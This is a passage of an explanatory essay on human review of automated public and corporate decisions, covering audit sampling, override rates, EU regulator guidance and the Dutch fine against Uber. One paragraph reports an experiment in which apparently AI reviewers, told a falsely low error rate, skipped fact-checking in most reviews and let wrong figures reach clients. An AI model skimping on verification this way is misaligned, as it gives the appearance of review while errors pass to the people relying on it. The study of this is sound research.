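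Checking every case also takes a lot of time. If an agency spends ten minutes on each of 100,000 decisions a year, it needs about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time employees. At one minute each, one employee could check them all but would have almost no time to read each file. Even reviewers with enough time may not improve decisions. When full-time lawyers at the US veterans' board read a random share of its draft decisions, reversals did not fall.

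*Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the time saved by checking less with the time spent repairing the errors that get through. The reviewers in its experiment appear to have been AI models, so the results illustrate the trade-off better than they predict human behaviour. When the experimenters told reviewers that 3% of drafts contained an error, although the real share was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no fact-checking, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they gave reviewers the true rate, every reviewer looked something up and no errors got through. Understating the error rate saved 21 minutes per draft, but each missed error took 600 minutes to repair, an average of 135 minutes per draft.

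The paper also suggests how much evidence an organisation needs before it stops checking. To be about 95% confident that the error rate is below some limit, it should find no errors in a random sample of about three divided by that limit. For a limit of 1%, the sample is 300 decisions. For an agency with 100,000 decisions, that is far less work than reviewing them all. But the result holds only for the kind of decision the agency sampled, and the agency would have to repeat the audit after changing the software.

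### What an override rate can show

Outside the laboratory, the most common measure of mandatory review is the override rate, or how often officials depart from the software's recommendation. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Counsellors could change the result, but the digital rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in about 0.6% of cases. In Spain, an external audit of VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police kept to its recommendations in 95% of cases.

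Those figures could result from careless officials or accurate software. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations and 200 are wrong. One official rejects exactly those 200, while another rejects 200 at random and catches about four of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 2%. The first official leaves no errors, but the second misses about 196 and adds about 196 more by rejecting correct recommendations.

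An override rate can be used to calculate the largest share of errors that officials could have corrected, but this requires an independent estimate of the error rate, which a random audit could provide. If 5% of the Polish classifications were wrong, counsellors who changed 0.6% of them corrected at most 12% of the errors. If 30% of VioGén's recommendations were wrong, officers who overrode 5% of them corrected at most a sixth of the errors.

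The counsellors' working conditions are more damning than the rate. According to the EDPS, they had too many cases, little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and some local managers discouraged or even banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Counsellors might therefore have left a classification unchanged even when they could see it was wrong.

Small differences in effort could have a similar effect. The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends cases for officials to act on. According to the campaign group Privacy International, which obtained documents about the tool, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests this will make them accept more wrong recommendations. But having to give reasons can also discourage arbitrary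 or prejudiced overrides of the kind Green describes. The Home Office could keep that benefit and remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason either way, at least in a random share of cases.

A high override rate isn't a good sign in itself either. Green points out that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if humans agree with the software too often, which gives reviewers a reason to disagree for the sake of it. If officials do need to correct a system constantly, it would be better to repair or abandon it.

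### What European regulators count as involvement

EU data protection authorities already discount a reviewer who routinely approves whatever the software proposes. The EDPS goes a little further in its 2025 paper. It wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is deciding by itself, and so to add effective oversight. The EDPS states in the paper that it isn't interpreting the law, so an organisation that ignored this advice would not necessarily break any rule.

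In May 2026 the EDPS followed up with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. Much of it concerns working conditions. Reviewers should have a maximum workload and no other tasks during their shift, and they should be able to stop the whole system without fear of punishment. The institution should track both how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the software, and plant test errors where this is safe.

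Under the checklist, at least two people should independently check decisions with legal or other serious effects. If each catches half of the errors, independently of the other, together they catch 75%. They will catch fewer if both tend to miss the same errors, or if the second person sees the first's decision and defers to it.

The checklist also includes appeals and regular samples of past decisions, both favourable and unfavourable, so it doesn't treat mandatory review as a substitute for either. It gives 10% of decisions as an example sampling rate. A fixed percentage is an odd way to set the sample size, because 400 random cases give almost as precise an estimate of the error rate among a million decisions as among 10,000.

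The largest recent penalty went to a company that had no reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR according to Reuters (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some accounts when ratings stayed low. Uber also had not told drivers enough about the automation, according to the official summary (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

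The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The timing of the review matters to drivers because they lost their income from Uber for as long as the suspension lasted, and even a successful appeal would have come after some of that loss.

The fine doesn't settle how much review is enough, because the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered a harder case, in which Uber argued that its staff had been involved in dismissing drivers for alleged fraud. The court found their part to be little more than symbolic. Uber is appealing the 2026 fine. According to Hennis's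 *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), the company says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

Complaints did expose this fault, but slowly. A French human rights group complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the decision came six years later, after Uber had stopped the practice.

### What the reviewer has to go on

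A reviewer who acts on request usually has the file and the affected person's account of what went wrong, and sometimes new evidence. In mandatory review, the reviewer usually has only the file and the software's recommendation, and both may rest on the same wrong data. Errors are also probably more common in appealed cases, so a reviewer handling appeals has more reason to stay alert.

An objection can also mislead the reviewer, since some people argue well for a bad case and a chatbot can now help them. The reviewer may also be reluctant to reverse a decision that the organisation has already defended, whereas someone who reviews it beforehand can correct it without embarrassing anyone.

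No published experiment seems to have tested how much an objection helps the reviewer. Researchers could give reviewers a mix of right and wrong decisions, attach the affected person's objection to a random half of each kind, and see whether the objections helped reviewers catch more errors or just led them to reverse more decisions. Another group of reviewers could receive new evidence without the objection, to separate the effect of the facts from that of the argument.

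The existing evidence suggests that reviewers often need new information to catch mistakes. In 45% of the wrong monetary denials of American unemployment benefits, the agency had followed its normal procedure and could not have detected the mistake. A second official reading the same file would have missed it too. California's new law on dismissals partly avoids this problem by requiring employers to compare the software's output with other evidence, such as a worker's personnel file.

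Mandatory review can also include the affected person. For example, Australian officials spoke to jobseekers before imposing a penalty. These conversations take longer than reading a recommendation, and some people will miss the call. The conversations also reveal only mistakes that the person or the official can recognise, so they did not stop the unlawful cancellations.
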